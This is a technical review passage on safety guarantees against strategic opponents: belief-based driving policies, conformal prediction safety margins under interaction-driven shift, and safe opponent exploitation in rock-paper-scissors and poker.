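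The contingency policy failed in 1.5% of crossings against a hostile opponent that ignored the policy's belief, and in 31.2% against one that deceived it by manipulating that belief. The Deception Game policy's failure rate rose only from 1% to 5.7%.

However, when the opponent broke the assumption, the Deception Game policy failed in 36.4% of crossings, more than four times as often as the worst-case policy. If safety comes first, the worst-case policy is the better choice against such an opponent, although it completed only 15.6% of its crossings. If progress also matters, the two policies are closer, because both failed slightly more than once for every two crossings they completed.

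The worst-case policy's failures also show how much the approximation matters. The policy failed more often when the opponent was restricted to plausible actions than when the opponent was unrestricted, but restricting the opponent could not hurt an exact worst-case solution. Hu and colleagues state that they can't guarantee safety when reinforcement learning approximates the solution.

In a separate run, the car initially assigned a probability of 0.92 to the person not crossing and 0.01 to each of eight other destinations, below the threshold of 0.05. The person crossed and later broke the plausibility assumption. The Deception Game policy still got the car past safely, because its calculations include unlikely types again when their probability rises. The most-likely-type and contingency policies collided, and the worst-case policy stopped the car until time ran out. This run shows that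 breaking the assumption need not lead to a crash, though one favorable run doesn't outweigh the 36.4%.

A third test replaced the list of types with a neural network that predicts 64 possible movements for another car at an intersection. Together with the physical state, these predictions gave the problem 200 variables. When the other car suddenly turned left across the ego car's path, the Deception Game and worst-case policies avoided it, while a planner that relied on the latest predictions collided. The test used a single intersection, with additional runs from other starting positions.

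### How much prior knowledge remains

The road-crossing tests needed no recordings. Hu and colleagues estimated the probability of each action from a bell curve centered on the middle of each type's speed range. A designer could get such ranges for a warehouse robot from its data sheet. The 64-movement predictor, by contrast, was trained on the full Waymo collection of recorded driving.

Choosing ε is harder without prior data on other agents. Hu and colleagues suggest testing the inference on a large dataset or taking a value guaranteed by another part of the system. A designer with neither has to guess how often the belief will miss a dangerous type, and the tests above show how badly an optimistic guess can turn out. Setting ε = 0 avoids the guess, but the car goes back to waiting.

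With several vehicles, Hu and colleagues treated the nearest one as the adversary at each moment. This worked in their examples, but it doesn't cover the pallet robot caught between two approaching robots in a narrow lane. A more recent paper, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), builds on this line of work and concerns belief-based neural safety filters that engineers can verify.

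## Keeping safety margins valid when others react

Inferring an opponent's type protects the ego agent only if the right type is on the list and the designer has guessed well which types to ignore. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, needs no list. The designer takes any predictor of the other agents' movements, measures its errors, and keeps the ego agent far enough from the other agents to allow for errors of that size. But the other agents may react to the extra distance, which changes the errors.

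### Turning past errors into a safety radius

Suppose that the pallet robot's software predicts that another robot will carry on in a straight line. For each crossing, the designer records the largest gap between the predicted and actual positions at any moment, which gives one error per crossing. If α is the tolerated share of misses, the safety radius after N crossings is the k-th smallest error, with

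k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the radius is the 95th smallest error.

If the next crossing resembles the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors. In the lowest 95 places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the first 99 errors, which is the radius. The next error therefore stays within the radius with a probability of at least 95%, however the errors are distributed. A poor predictor makes the radius larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. With fewer than 19 crossings, no recorded error is large enough for a 95% guarantee, so the radius is infinite.

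The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally probable. Independent crossings with the same mix of opponents and the same ego policy satisfy this.

The planner then keeps the ego robot outside a tube of this radius around the predicted path. If the radius is 0.6 m and the required clearance is 0.5 m, the pallet robot stays at least 1.1 m from the predicted position at every step. As long as the other robot stays inside the tube, the two are at least 0.5 m apart. This satisfies the chance constraint from the first section for the whole crossing, with d = 0.05.

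### How a new radius changes the errors

Suppose the other robot swerves more, to either side, the closer the pallet robot passes. Suppose also that when the pallet robot plans with a radius of r metres, a radius of 1.2 − 0.5r metres would cover 95% of the errors.

The designer first records crossings with no margin (r = 0) and gets a radius of 1.2 m. With that radius, the pallet robot passes farther away and the other robot swerves less, so 0.6 m would now be enough. To save time, the designer recalibrates and sets the radius to 0.6 m. The pallet robot then passes closer, the other robot swerves more, and the required radius rises to 0.9 m. If the errors are spread evenly from zero upwards, 37% of them exceed the 0.6 m radius instead of 5%.

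Both calibrations were correct for the crossings the designer had recorded, but each changed the crossings that followed, an effect called interaction-driven distribution shift. The only radius that fits the errors it produces is 0.8 m, because 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

### Recalibrating until the radius settles

One solution is to keep recalibrating until the radius stops changing. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, run the planner with the current radius q, calculate a new one, q̂, from the resulting errors, and then move only part of the way:

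q_next = (1 − w)q + w q̂

The weight w, between 0 and 1, smooths the changes. The planner predicts and plans again at every step, with a separate radius for each number of steps ahead.

The convergence proof uses two constants. L_MPC limits how much the distribution of runs can change when the radius changes, and L_CP limits how much the calibrated radius can change when that distribution changes. If L_MPC × L_CP is less than 1, repeated calibration converges to a single radius and a single distribution of runs. In the example above, the combined effect is 0.5, so the gap between the radius and 0.8 m halves each round, from 0.4 m to 0.2 m to 0.1 m.

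Smoothing can also help when the condition fails. If each extra metre of radius reduced the errors by 1.2 m, unsmoothed recalibration would swing further from the right value every round. With w = 0.8, the swings would shrink by about a quarter each round. But smoothing can't help if each extra metre of radius increases the errors by more than 1 m.

Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, which seems optimistic. They measure changes in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that runs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose every crossing has an error of 0.5 m, and then the error rises to 1.5 m in slightly more than 5% of crossings because some robots stop yielding. The average change is about 0.05 m, but the 95% radius jumps by 1 m, about 20 times as much. Opponents that either yield or don't could easily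 cause such jumps.

The safety guarantee applies only once the radius has settled. In the first round the radius is zero, so there is no margin. In Binny and Dixit's two-agent test, a planner without a margin collided in 43% of runs, a rate that is acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse.

Four approaches were compared in simulations with two and three agents. A "miss" occurred when an agent was outside its predicted region, and the designers allowed a miss rate of up to 15% with two agents and 10% with three. A run succeeded if the ego agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred.

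| Approach | Two agents: collisions | Misses | Success | Three agents: collisions | Misses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% | – | 57% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The one-time calibration was far too cautious with two agents, sometimes leading to deadlock, and with three agents it missed four times as often as the designers allowed. All three methods with a margin used the same total number of calibration runs, so the methods that calibrated repeatedly didn't benefit from extra data.

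Binny and Dixit report that success rates improved by up to 9.6%. This matches the relative increase in the three-agent test, where the version that also retrains the predictor raised the success rate from 88.5% to 97.0%, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. Recalibration alone succeeded slightly less often than one-time calibration in that test, so retraining the predictor may account for much of the improvement. With recalibration alone, the radius also began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds after it had apparently settled.

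### Allowing for the reaction in advance

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim for safety in every round, including the first. They start with a radius large enough to be safe. Each new radius must cover the errors just measured, plus the most that the change in the ego agent's plan could increase them.

To calculate this growth, they assume that the other agents' movements depend smoothly on their own state and on the ego agent's state and actions. There is then a constant β such that changing the ego agent's controls by at most u moves the other agents by at most βu at any time during the run. If the plan in turn changes by at most L per metre of radius, the errors can grow by at most κ = βL metres for each metre by which the radius changes. With q for the measured radius and r for the current one,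 the next radius must satisfy

r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|

For κ < 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if the measured radius q is no larger than r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) otherwise.

The table applies the three rules to the earlier example. It shows each radius in metres, followed in brackets by the radius the pallet robot would actually need. The smoothed version uses w = 0.8, and the last column uses κ = 0.75, which is more cautious than the true value of 0.5.

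| Round | Recalibration | Smoothed recalibration | With a bound on the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (1.2) | 0 (1.2) | 2 (0.2) |
| 1 | 1.2 (0.6) | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.97 (0.71) |
| 2 | 0.6 (0.9) | 0.77 (0.82) | 0.82 (0.79) |
| 3 | 0.9 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.80) |

In the last column, the radius is never too small. This requires both the larger starting radius and the bound. Without the bound, the designer would cut the radius straight from 2 m to the measured 0.2 m, but the pallet robot would then need 1.1 m.

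The result depends on κ. A designer who guessed κ = 0.2 would choose a radius of 0.5 m in the first update, but the pallet robot would need 0.95 m. If the errors were evenly spread, they would exceed the chosen radius in half of the crossings.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that after each update, the new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided that a plan exists for the new radius. With 1,000 calibration runs and α = 0.1, they use the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st to allow for an unlucky set of runs. The guarantee then holds with 95% confidence in each round. The remaining 5% can add up over many rounds, so the theorem does not give 95% confidence that 20 successive updates are all safe.

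They also prove that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3. This condition is stricter than necessary when the radius starts too large, as in the table. In that case, any κ below 1 that truly bounds the reaction is enough if sampling noise is negligible.

Like Arora's assumption, the smoothness assumption excludes opponents that switch abruptly. The ego agent's plan can also jump, for example from passing behind another robot to passing in front of it, and no finite L covers such a jump. A second version of the method handles this better, though it is slower and still needs β. It calculates the actual plan for each candidate radius and measures how much that plan differs from the current one.

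The constant β can be very large. If a small difference in an opponent's position can grow by 10% per step, it can grow 117-fold over 50 steps. Designers may estimate β from data instead, but the proof requires β to be a true upper bound.

### Tests with a pedestrian and quadcopters

In the first test, a car passed a simulated pedestrian who walked at a steady speed but also moved away from the car, faster as it got closer. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. They ran 1,000 trials per round and aimed to keep the pedestrian inside the tube in 90% of them.

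Both versions of the method maintained the target coverage, and the radius settled near 0.78 in the simulation's units of distance. A rule that recalibrated every round without allowing for the reaction kept the pedestrian inside the tube in almost no trials in the early rounds, but recovered as the radius settled. Two rules that calibrated only once had a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero. Their plans were more efficient, but only because their margins were too small.

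Leaving the tube doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, though. The simulated pedestrian always moved directly away from the car, so many of the prediction errors probably made a collision less likely. The test is therefore strong evidence that calibration can fail, but it tells us less about how dangerous the failure is.

The second test put an ego quadcopter among five others. A barrier filter kept it outside the tubes around their predicted paths. Over five rounds, the tube radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and the reward for progress rose from 1.6 to 2.68. The researchers set κ to 0.6, which is outside the range covered by their convergence theorem, but the radius still settled.

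All four rules in this test avoided every collision, including those that didn't allow for reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had trained together to avoid collisions and reacted little to changes in the ego agent's policy. The test therefore shows that their method can reduce an overcautious margin, but not that the added bound prevents accidents.

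The way the researchers combined the five quadcopters' errors also weakens the guarantee. They calculated a radius for each quadcopter separately and used the largest. This guarantees that each one stays in its tube with 90% probability, but the probability that all five do so at once could be as low as 50%. Measured coverage still stayed above 90%. Calibrating on the largest error among the five in each run would extend the 90% guarantee to all five at once.

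In both tests, the ego agent avoided positions predicted before the run and did not update those predictions as the others moved. The radius therefore had to cover everything the others might do until the end of the run. A robot that updates its predictions during the run could usually use a smaller radius.

### Calibration without other agents

The same circular problem can arise when the only unknown is the robot's own physics. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts that a positive control input increases the state x, but the input actually decreases x. Safety requires x ≥ 0. All the calibration runs use the same negative input, which increases x, so every run is safe.

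The designer then adds a margin for the measured model error to a barrier filter. Near x = 0, the filter applies a positive input because the model predicts that this will increase x, but the input pushes the system out of the safe set. A larger margin makes the filter push harder, so increasing it doesn't always compensate for data from the wrong policy. The paper adapts the idea of bounding the change between rounds to this problem, replacing other agents' reactions with model errors.

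### Calibrating a team

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to a team of robots that calibrate their margins together. It combines the robots' errors into one score per mission for each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones. If all robots must stay within their margins, the score is the largest error in the class. If one of five may exceed its margin, the score is the second-largest error. The robots calculate the scores by exchanging messages with their neighbors, without a central computer.

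Errors within a mission are allowed to depend on one another because each mission counts as one observation. After a batch of missions, the robots combine the calibrated scores with a bound on how much a change in margins could alter those scores. If no new margins satisfy the bound, the robots return to their initial margins, which must already be safe.

In one simulation, six drones shared a load. The researchers derived the bounds from the drones' control rules, then compared pairs of missions that differed only in their margins. Every observed change was within the bounds. The final margins covered the errors in 99.9% of missions for the light-lift drones and 96.1% for the heavy-lift drones, against a target of 90%.

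In another simulation, 24 ground vehicles and drones moved in formation around obstacles. Without the allowance for changing margins, coverage fell below the 90% target and more robots collided. When each robot calibrated alone, coverage for the drones also fell below the target after the fifth round.

Cherenson and Panagou can calculate how the robots react because they know the whole team's control software. The pallet robot's designer could use the method for the firm's own fleet, but won't have access to rival robots' scores or control rules.

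### Adjusting the radius during use

Other methods adjust the margin continuously instead of between batches. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) does this with observations from a single run, so the planner can react when its predictions get worse. A simple variant adjusts the radius directly. For a target miss rate of 5%, the designer could add 0.19 m after every miss and subtract 0.01 m after every success, so that the changes balance when one crossing in 20 is a miss.

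If the errors have an upper limit, the radius can't keep rising or falling forever, so the long-run share of misses must approach 5%. This doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even if the other agents change their behavior. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) states the general result that the average error rate converges to the designer's target.

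But an average miss rate doesn't show when the misses occur. Suppose the radius is 1.2 m and the pallet robot then has 100 quiet crossings with almost no prediction errors, so the radius falls to 0.2 m. If the other robots then start swerving by 1.2 m, the next six crossings are all misses, at radii of 0.2, 0.39, 0.58, 0.77, 0.96 and 1.15 m. The radius then reaches 1.34 m and covers the next 14 crossings. The miss rate over all 120 crossings is exactly 5%, but all six misses came in a row just after the other robots changed their behavior.

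An opponent could cause this on purpose by behaving predictably until the radius has shrunk. Like low regret, a good long-run average doesn't rule out several collisions in a row.

AdaptNC, a 2026 method by Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, adjusts both the radius and how it scores errors while the system runs. According to Cherenson and Panagou, its guarantee also covers only the long-run average. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends coverage from single steps to several steps ahead, but its safety guarantee is also long-run. A designer could still use such methods to detect changes in behavior and have the robot slow down or stop after the first miss.

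### Where the first radius comes from

Conformal prediction reduces the need for prior data because the designer can collect prediction errors by interacting with the other agents, without records of their goals or past strategies. Unlike ASRL's training, the calibration can use the actual robots in the lane.

The first round still needs a margin from another source. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest a radius large enough for any permitted ego policy, which a designer could calculate from physical limits. If another robot is travelling at 2 m/s and could stop almost immediately, it might be 10 m from its predicted position after five seconds. With a 10 m radius, the pallet robot would wait until the lane was almost empty. This is safe but provides little data on how the others react when it enters in front of them. Switching from waiting to entering is also a large change of plan, so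 the bound on the reaction may be too large to permit it.

The constant β is also prior knowledge. To estimate it from interaction, the designer has to probe the other robots' reactions and so take the risks the bound is supposed to limit.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, train a model to generate synthetic calibration data, either trajectories or errors, for different values of an observable quantity such as traffic density. During use, they observe the current value, generate suitable data and enlarge the radius to allow for differences between the model and reality. This could provide a first radius without dangerous trials, but the model has to learn from recordings or a simulator. The method also helps only with changes the robot can observe, and no observable quantity like traffic density reveals a rival's private strategy.

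At 100 crossings a day, a round of 1,000 crossings takes ten days. The other robots must not change their software during that round or the next, because the bound on the reaction covers only changes caused by the ego agent's new plan. The crossings also have to be independent, which is doubtful when the pallet robot keeps meeting the same few robots and they remember past encounters.

A strategic opponent can exploit the calibration itself. With Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' settings, the 939th smallest of 1,000 errors determines the measured radius. A rival that swerves widely in 62 of the 1,000 crossings can therefore make the pallet robot keep its distance throughout the next round. In a race, a driver gains more by doing the opposite and keeping to a predictable line only while the ego car is calibrating. Recording errors during the race would reveal the change only after the ego car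 had relied on a radius that was too small.

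## Limiting losses while exploiting an opponent's mistakes

An opponent can exploit the ego agent's adaptation by behaving predictably while the agent is calibrating and then changing its behavior. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play protects the agent but may gain nothing from the opponent's mistakes. Game theorists have therefore looked for strategies that profit from mistakes while keeping the possible loss below a stated limit.

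### What a given risk can buy

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player believes its opponent picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper would then earn ½ − ¼ = 0.25 points per round. If the opponent instead always plays scissors, the player loses 1 point per round.

A cautious player could play paper with probability p and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. The equilibrium part averages zero against any opponent, so the mixture earns 0.25p if the belief is right and loses up to p if it is wrong.

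A player who cared only about average earnings would never mix in this way. Suppose the belief is right with probability c, and the opponent always plays scissors when it is wrong. The mixture then earns p(0.25c − (1 − c)) on average. This is positive only when c is above 0.8, so the best p is 1 when c is above 0.8 and 0 when it is below. Intermediate values of p make sense for a player who doesn't know c and wants to limit losses.

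The simple mixture earns less than that limit allows. An ε-safe best response is the strategy that earns most against the believed opponent among all strategies whose exploitability is at most ε. For ε = 0.2, the mixture plays paper 47% of the time and the other two moves 27% each, and earns 0.05. The ε-safe best response plays rock 33%, paper 53% and scissors 13% of the time, and earns 0.10 with the same exploitability. Compared with playing each move equally often, it adds paper only by reducing scissors, the worst move against rock.

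| Largest possible loss per round | Simple mixture earns | ε-safe best response earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The better strategy gets two thirds of the available gain for one third of the risk, and the remaining gain is expensive.

The trade-off is less favorable in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) compares a player's earnings with those of a best response to the real opponent. It measures the shortfall when the player's belief about the opponent is right and the largest possible shortfall when it is wrong. Equilibrium play has a shortfall of 1 in both cases. Reducing the first shortfall to 1 − λ raises the second to at least 1 + λ, and a simple mixture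 of equilibrium play and the best response to the belief achieves this bound.

### Restricted Nash response

Computing an ε-safe best response directly is impractical in large games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, note that earlier work had managed it only for rock-paper-scissors. They propose solving a modified game instead. With probability q, the opponent has to follow the ego player's model of it, σ_fix. The rest of the time, it may play anything. The ego player's strategy π then solves

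max over π of [q u(π, σ_fix) + (1 − q) min over σ of u(π, σ)]

where u is the ego player's expected payoff. The result is a restricted Nash response. At q = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy, and at q = 1 it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that for every q above zero it is an ε-safe best response for some ε, so no other strategy with the same worst case earns more against the model.

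They suggest thinking of q as the share of play that the model predicts correctly. If a rival releases a new version of its program, for example, a designer might expect it to play 75% of hands as before and want protection on the other 25%.

The designer, however, sets q rather than the risk itself, and changing q can leave the risk the same or make it jump. In the rock-paper-scissors example, any q below 2/3 gives equilibrium play. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the solution plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, which risks 1/3. Above 8/9, it plays only paper. A designer who wanted to risk 0.2 would have to set q to exactly 2/3, where many strategies tie. In poker, which has far more decisions, Johanson and colleagues found a range of intermediate strategies, and giving up a little of the gain against the model greatly reduced exploitability.

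Their experiments with two-player limit Texas hold'em also show why the protection is needed. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. For each of seven poker programs, they built a model from observed hands and computed an approximate best response.

Each response did well against its target. The one aimed at a weak program called A60 won 2,170 per hand against it, but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other programs. The other six responses lost to A60, although an approximate equilibrium strategy beat it by 93. Five of the seven responses lost on average across all opponents. The equilibrium strategy did not lose to any opponent and won 56 on average.

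Building each model typically took 5 million hands, and a reasonable response required at least a million. Johanson and colleagues got the most useful hands by having the program they were modelling play an opponent that called or raised at random, which led the program into a wide range of situations. Watching it play itself or a near-equilibrium player took considerably more hands, for the same reason that logs of expert play were so uninformative earlier. A rival that keeps its strategy private won't play a million hands against a random player, so getting a good model remains a problem, even though the restricted response limits the damage from a bad one.

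### Gifts from the opponent

Both methods above accept some risk from the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, asked whether a player can exploit an opponent in a repeated game without ever risking the value of the game. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible and then disproved their conjecture, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

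The solution depends on gifts, which are opponent strategies that are not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the ego player. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the ego player earns more than the value of the game without taking any risk, and can risk the surplus later.

In plain rock-paper-scissors, an opponent cannot give gifts. The only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with equal probability, which has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent strategy. Every opponent strategy, even always playing rock, is therefore a best response to it.

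In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has a fourth move, "stumble", which loses one point to rock, paper and scissors. The value of the game is still zero and the uniform mixture is still the ego player's only equilibrium strategy, but the ego player gains one point each time the opponent stumbles.

The ego player keeps a running total k, which starts at zero, and in each round t plays a strategy πₜ with exploitability of at most kₜ. After seeing the opponent's move aₜ, it updates the total:

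kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(πₜ, aₜ) − v

where v is the value of the game. If the opponent stumbles in the first round, k rises to 1, and the ego player may now play paper for certain. If the opponent replies with scissors, k drops to 0 and the ego player returns to the uniform mixture. If the opponent plays rock, k rises to 2.

The total k can never become negative, because no strategy may risk more than its current value. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the ego player's expected winnings equal Tv plus the final value of k, so they are at least Tv.

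The update uses the expected payoff u(πₜ, aₜ), averaged over the ego player's own random choices, rather than the points it actually won, because those can come from luck rather than the opponent's mistakes. Suppose that in two rounds of plain rock-paper-scissors, a player starts with the uniform mixture, then plays paper if it won the first round and repeats the mixture otherwise. An opponent who knows this will answer paper with scissors. A third of the time, the player wins the first round and loses the second, for a total of zero. Another third of the time, it loses the first round and on average gains nothing in the second. Ties also average zero, so its expected total is −1/3.

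In poker, a player can't observe much of the opponent's strategy because the opponent's cards are hidden. The version that Jeary and Turrini describe therefore assumes that the opponent plays the most damaging strategy consistent with the cards and actions seen, so the total k includes only mistakes that are certain from those observations. The player waits until k covers the full risk of a best response to its model of the opponent, then switches to that response. A player could also use the total gradually. Ganzfried notes in later work that playing ε-safe best responses with a changing ε can keep repeated play safe.

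Nobody can compute the equilibria of large games exactly, so Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst-case payoff of the ego player's starting strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that strategy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, which averages −0.25 per round at worst. Each time the opponent plays rock, the ego player averages 0, which counts as a gift of 0.25. After three such rounds, k is 0.75, enough for the ego player to play only paper. The relaxed version therefore finds gifts even in rock-paper-scissors, but it guarantees only −0.25 per round. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) make a similar adjustment in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, arguing that the traditional standard is too strict when limited computation makes even non-exploiting strategies exploitable.

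Other rules permit a small loss without waiting for gifts. McCracken and Bowling's rule from 2004 adds an allowance of β/t to the running total in round t. With β = 1, the allowances add up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, or 0.0075 per round. Over ten rounds they add up to 2.9 points, or 0.29 per round, so the limit gives little protection in a short match. The low-regret learners discussed under live interaction allow larger losses. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) describes them as risking a loss of order √T for possible winnings of order T. Over 10,000 rounds, that means risking something like 100 points, while always playing paper against the half-rock opponent would win 2,500.

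### Opponents with short memories, and how they can cheat

Gifts are a slow way to profit from an opponent who is merely predictable. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) sets a different standard for repeated games. The designer targets opponents whose next move depends only on the last K joint actions, with K no larger than some limit. The learner must, with high probability, come close to the best-response payoff against these opponents, and it must eventually secure close to its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee, against anyone else. It must also reach an equilibrium when it plays a copy of itself.

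Against an opponent in the target class, the recent history acts as the state of an ordinary single-agent problem. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays the move that would have beaten the learner's last one. After the learner plays rock, the opponent plays paper, so the learner can win every round by playing scissors, then paper, then rock, and repeating. To discover this pattern, the learner has to see how the opponent responds to each of the nine joint actions possible in the previous round. If the opponent's memory covers three rounds, the learner has 729 histories to test.

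The learner needs to know only the limit in advance, not K. But its safety guarantee applies to the long run and allows losses while it explores.

An opponent with a longer memory can also pretend to have a short one. Suppose it favors rock for 200 rounds while the ego player observes it and plays the uniform mixture. The opponent gives up nothing by doing this, because every strategy averages zero against that mixture. Once the ego player switches to paper, the opponent plays scissors. If the ego player takes 20 rounds to notice, it loses 20 points, and the opponent can start again. A limit of 0.2 per round would reduce the loss to 4 points. Under the gift rule there is no loss, because k is still zero and the ego player never leaves the mixture. In games that do offer gifts, the opponent has to give up points to mislead the ego player, which then risks no more than the points it has gained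 from those gifts.

A learner built to exploit others is therefore an especially attractive target, as the extortion of best-responding agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma showed.

### Learning from a few encounters

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (2011) describes a method that builds its model of the opponent during play. The method keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's real one with high probability, rather than a single estimate. Its expected payoff stays above the minimax payoff with high probability.

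In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper earns, on average, the opponent's frequency of rock minus its frequency of scissors. If the data indicate that the opponent plays rock at least 40% of the time and scissors at most 35%, paper earns at least 0.05 per round. With less data, the set of plausible opponent strategies might include one with 30% rock and 45% scissors. Paper would lose 0.15 per round against that strategy, so the player should stay with the uniform mixture. The method also ran on a robot that prepared to return a human's table-tennis serves. The method gives no protection against an opponent who makes mistakes on purpose and then changes strategy to exploit the player's response, because the set describes only the strategy behind past play.

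In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) use a prior belief that is close to an equilibrium. Before the agent meets its real opponent, they train five policies for each side against one another in simulation, a small version of the populations discussed earlier. They use the five opponent policies to approximate equilibrium play, reasoning that an agent with no information should first of all be hard to exploit.

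The ego agent then plays ten episodes against the new opponent and fits a model π of it by minimizing

D(ensemble, π) + λ₁ L_imitation + λ₂ L_reward

The first term keeps the model close to the five trained policies, the second makes it match the actions seen in the ten episodes, and the third makes it good at beating the ego agent. The ego agent continues training in simulation against this model. Wu and colleagues' conservative method for logged data similarly combines recorded habits with an opponent that looks for weaknesses.

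Shen and How tested the method on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". The ego agent controlled some of each robot's joints and tried to move it forward, while the opponent controlled the others and tried to move it backward. The new opponent had trained to beat the ego agent's policies. While the ego agent adapted to it, a second opponent trained to exploit each change.

In the table, adaptation measures success against the first opponent and robustness measures success against the second. Training directly against the first opponent's true policy scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, while training only against the five policies scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

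| Method | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without the ensemble term | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without the imitation term | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without the reward term | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Leaving out the ensemble term improved adaptation slightly but made the agent easier to exploit than if it had trained on the opponent's true policy. The full method achieved at least half of the possible adaptation from ten episodes and kept most of the robustness.

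These measurements do not prove a limit on losses, though. The second opponent is a single learner that started from the first opponent's policy, so a different learner might find a weakness that this one missed. Shen and How also chose λ₁ and λ₂ using results against the same two opponents, which a designer could not do before facing a real opponent.

### Checking a response before using it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, don't rely on the opponent model for safety at all. Their method, CS-RNR, starts from an equilibrium strategy and no data on the opponent. It updates its play at set points during a match:

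1. It groups the opponent's decisions into broad situations and counts how often each action occurs in each of them.
2. It puts a confidence interval around every frequency and flags those that clearly differ from equilibrium play. The probability of even one false flag in a whole match is at most 5%, given some idealizing assumptions and an opponent that doesn't change.
3. It builds a model with the smallest deviations that fit the intervals.
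4. It computes a restricted response to the model, for a q between 0 and 0.9.
5. It calculates the most that any opponent could win against this response in the original game, and uses the response only if the loss relative to the value of the game is within a budget ε_max.

If the response fails the check, the method tries a lower q. Because step 5 does not use the model, a bad model can reduce the ego player's gain but cannot push the expected loss above the budget, even if the opponent knows the ego player's strategy and adapts to it.

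The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Half of the 24 opponents played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. Each match lasted 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Gains are measured in chips per hand above the value of the game, over the last fifth of each match.

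| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Largest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the known opponent | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Waiting until test hands prove profitable | 0.034 | 11 | not certified |
| Half best response to the model, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with fixed q = 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The simple mixture gained slightly more than CS-RNR but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. The fixed restricted response did almost as well as CS-RNR and happened to stay within the budget, so most of the benefit seems to come from the restricted response itself. The check adds knowledge of the worst case before the strategy is used. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed q of 0.7 would have exceeded the budget by 65%.

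Li and Huang also tested CS-RNR against opponents designed to exploit it. One opponent played badly until CS-RNR began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget, which lost more than 3 chips on some hands. Against an opponent that computed a best response every time CS-RNR changed its strategy, the worst expected loss was 0.063 chips per hand, compared with an average of 1.79 without a budget. In all, 36,000 test hands in three games stayed within the calculated limits, allowing for small numerical errors. The limits follow mathematically from step 5, so this result mainly confirms that the software computes them correctly.

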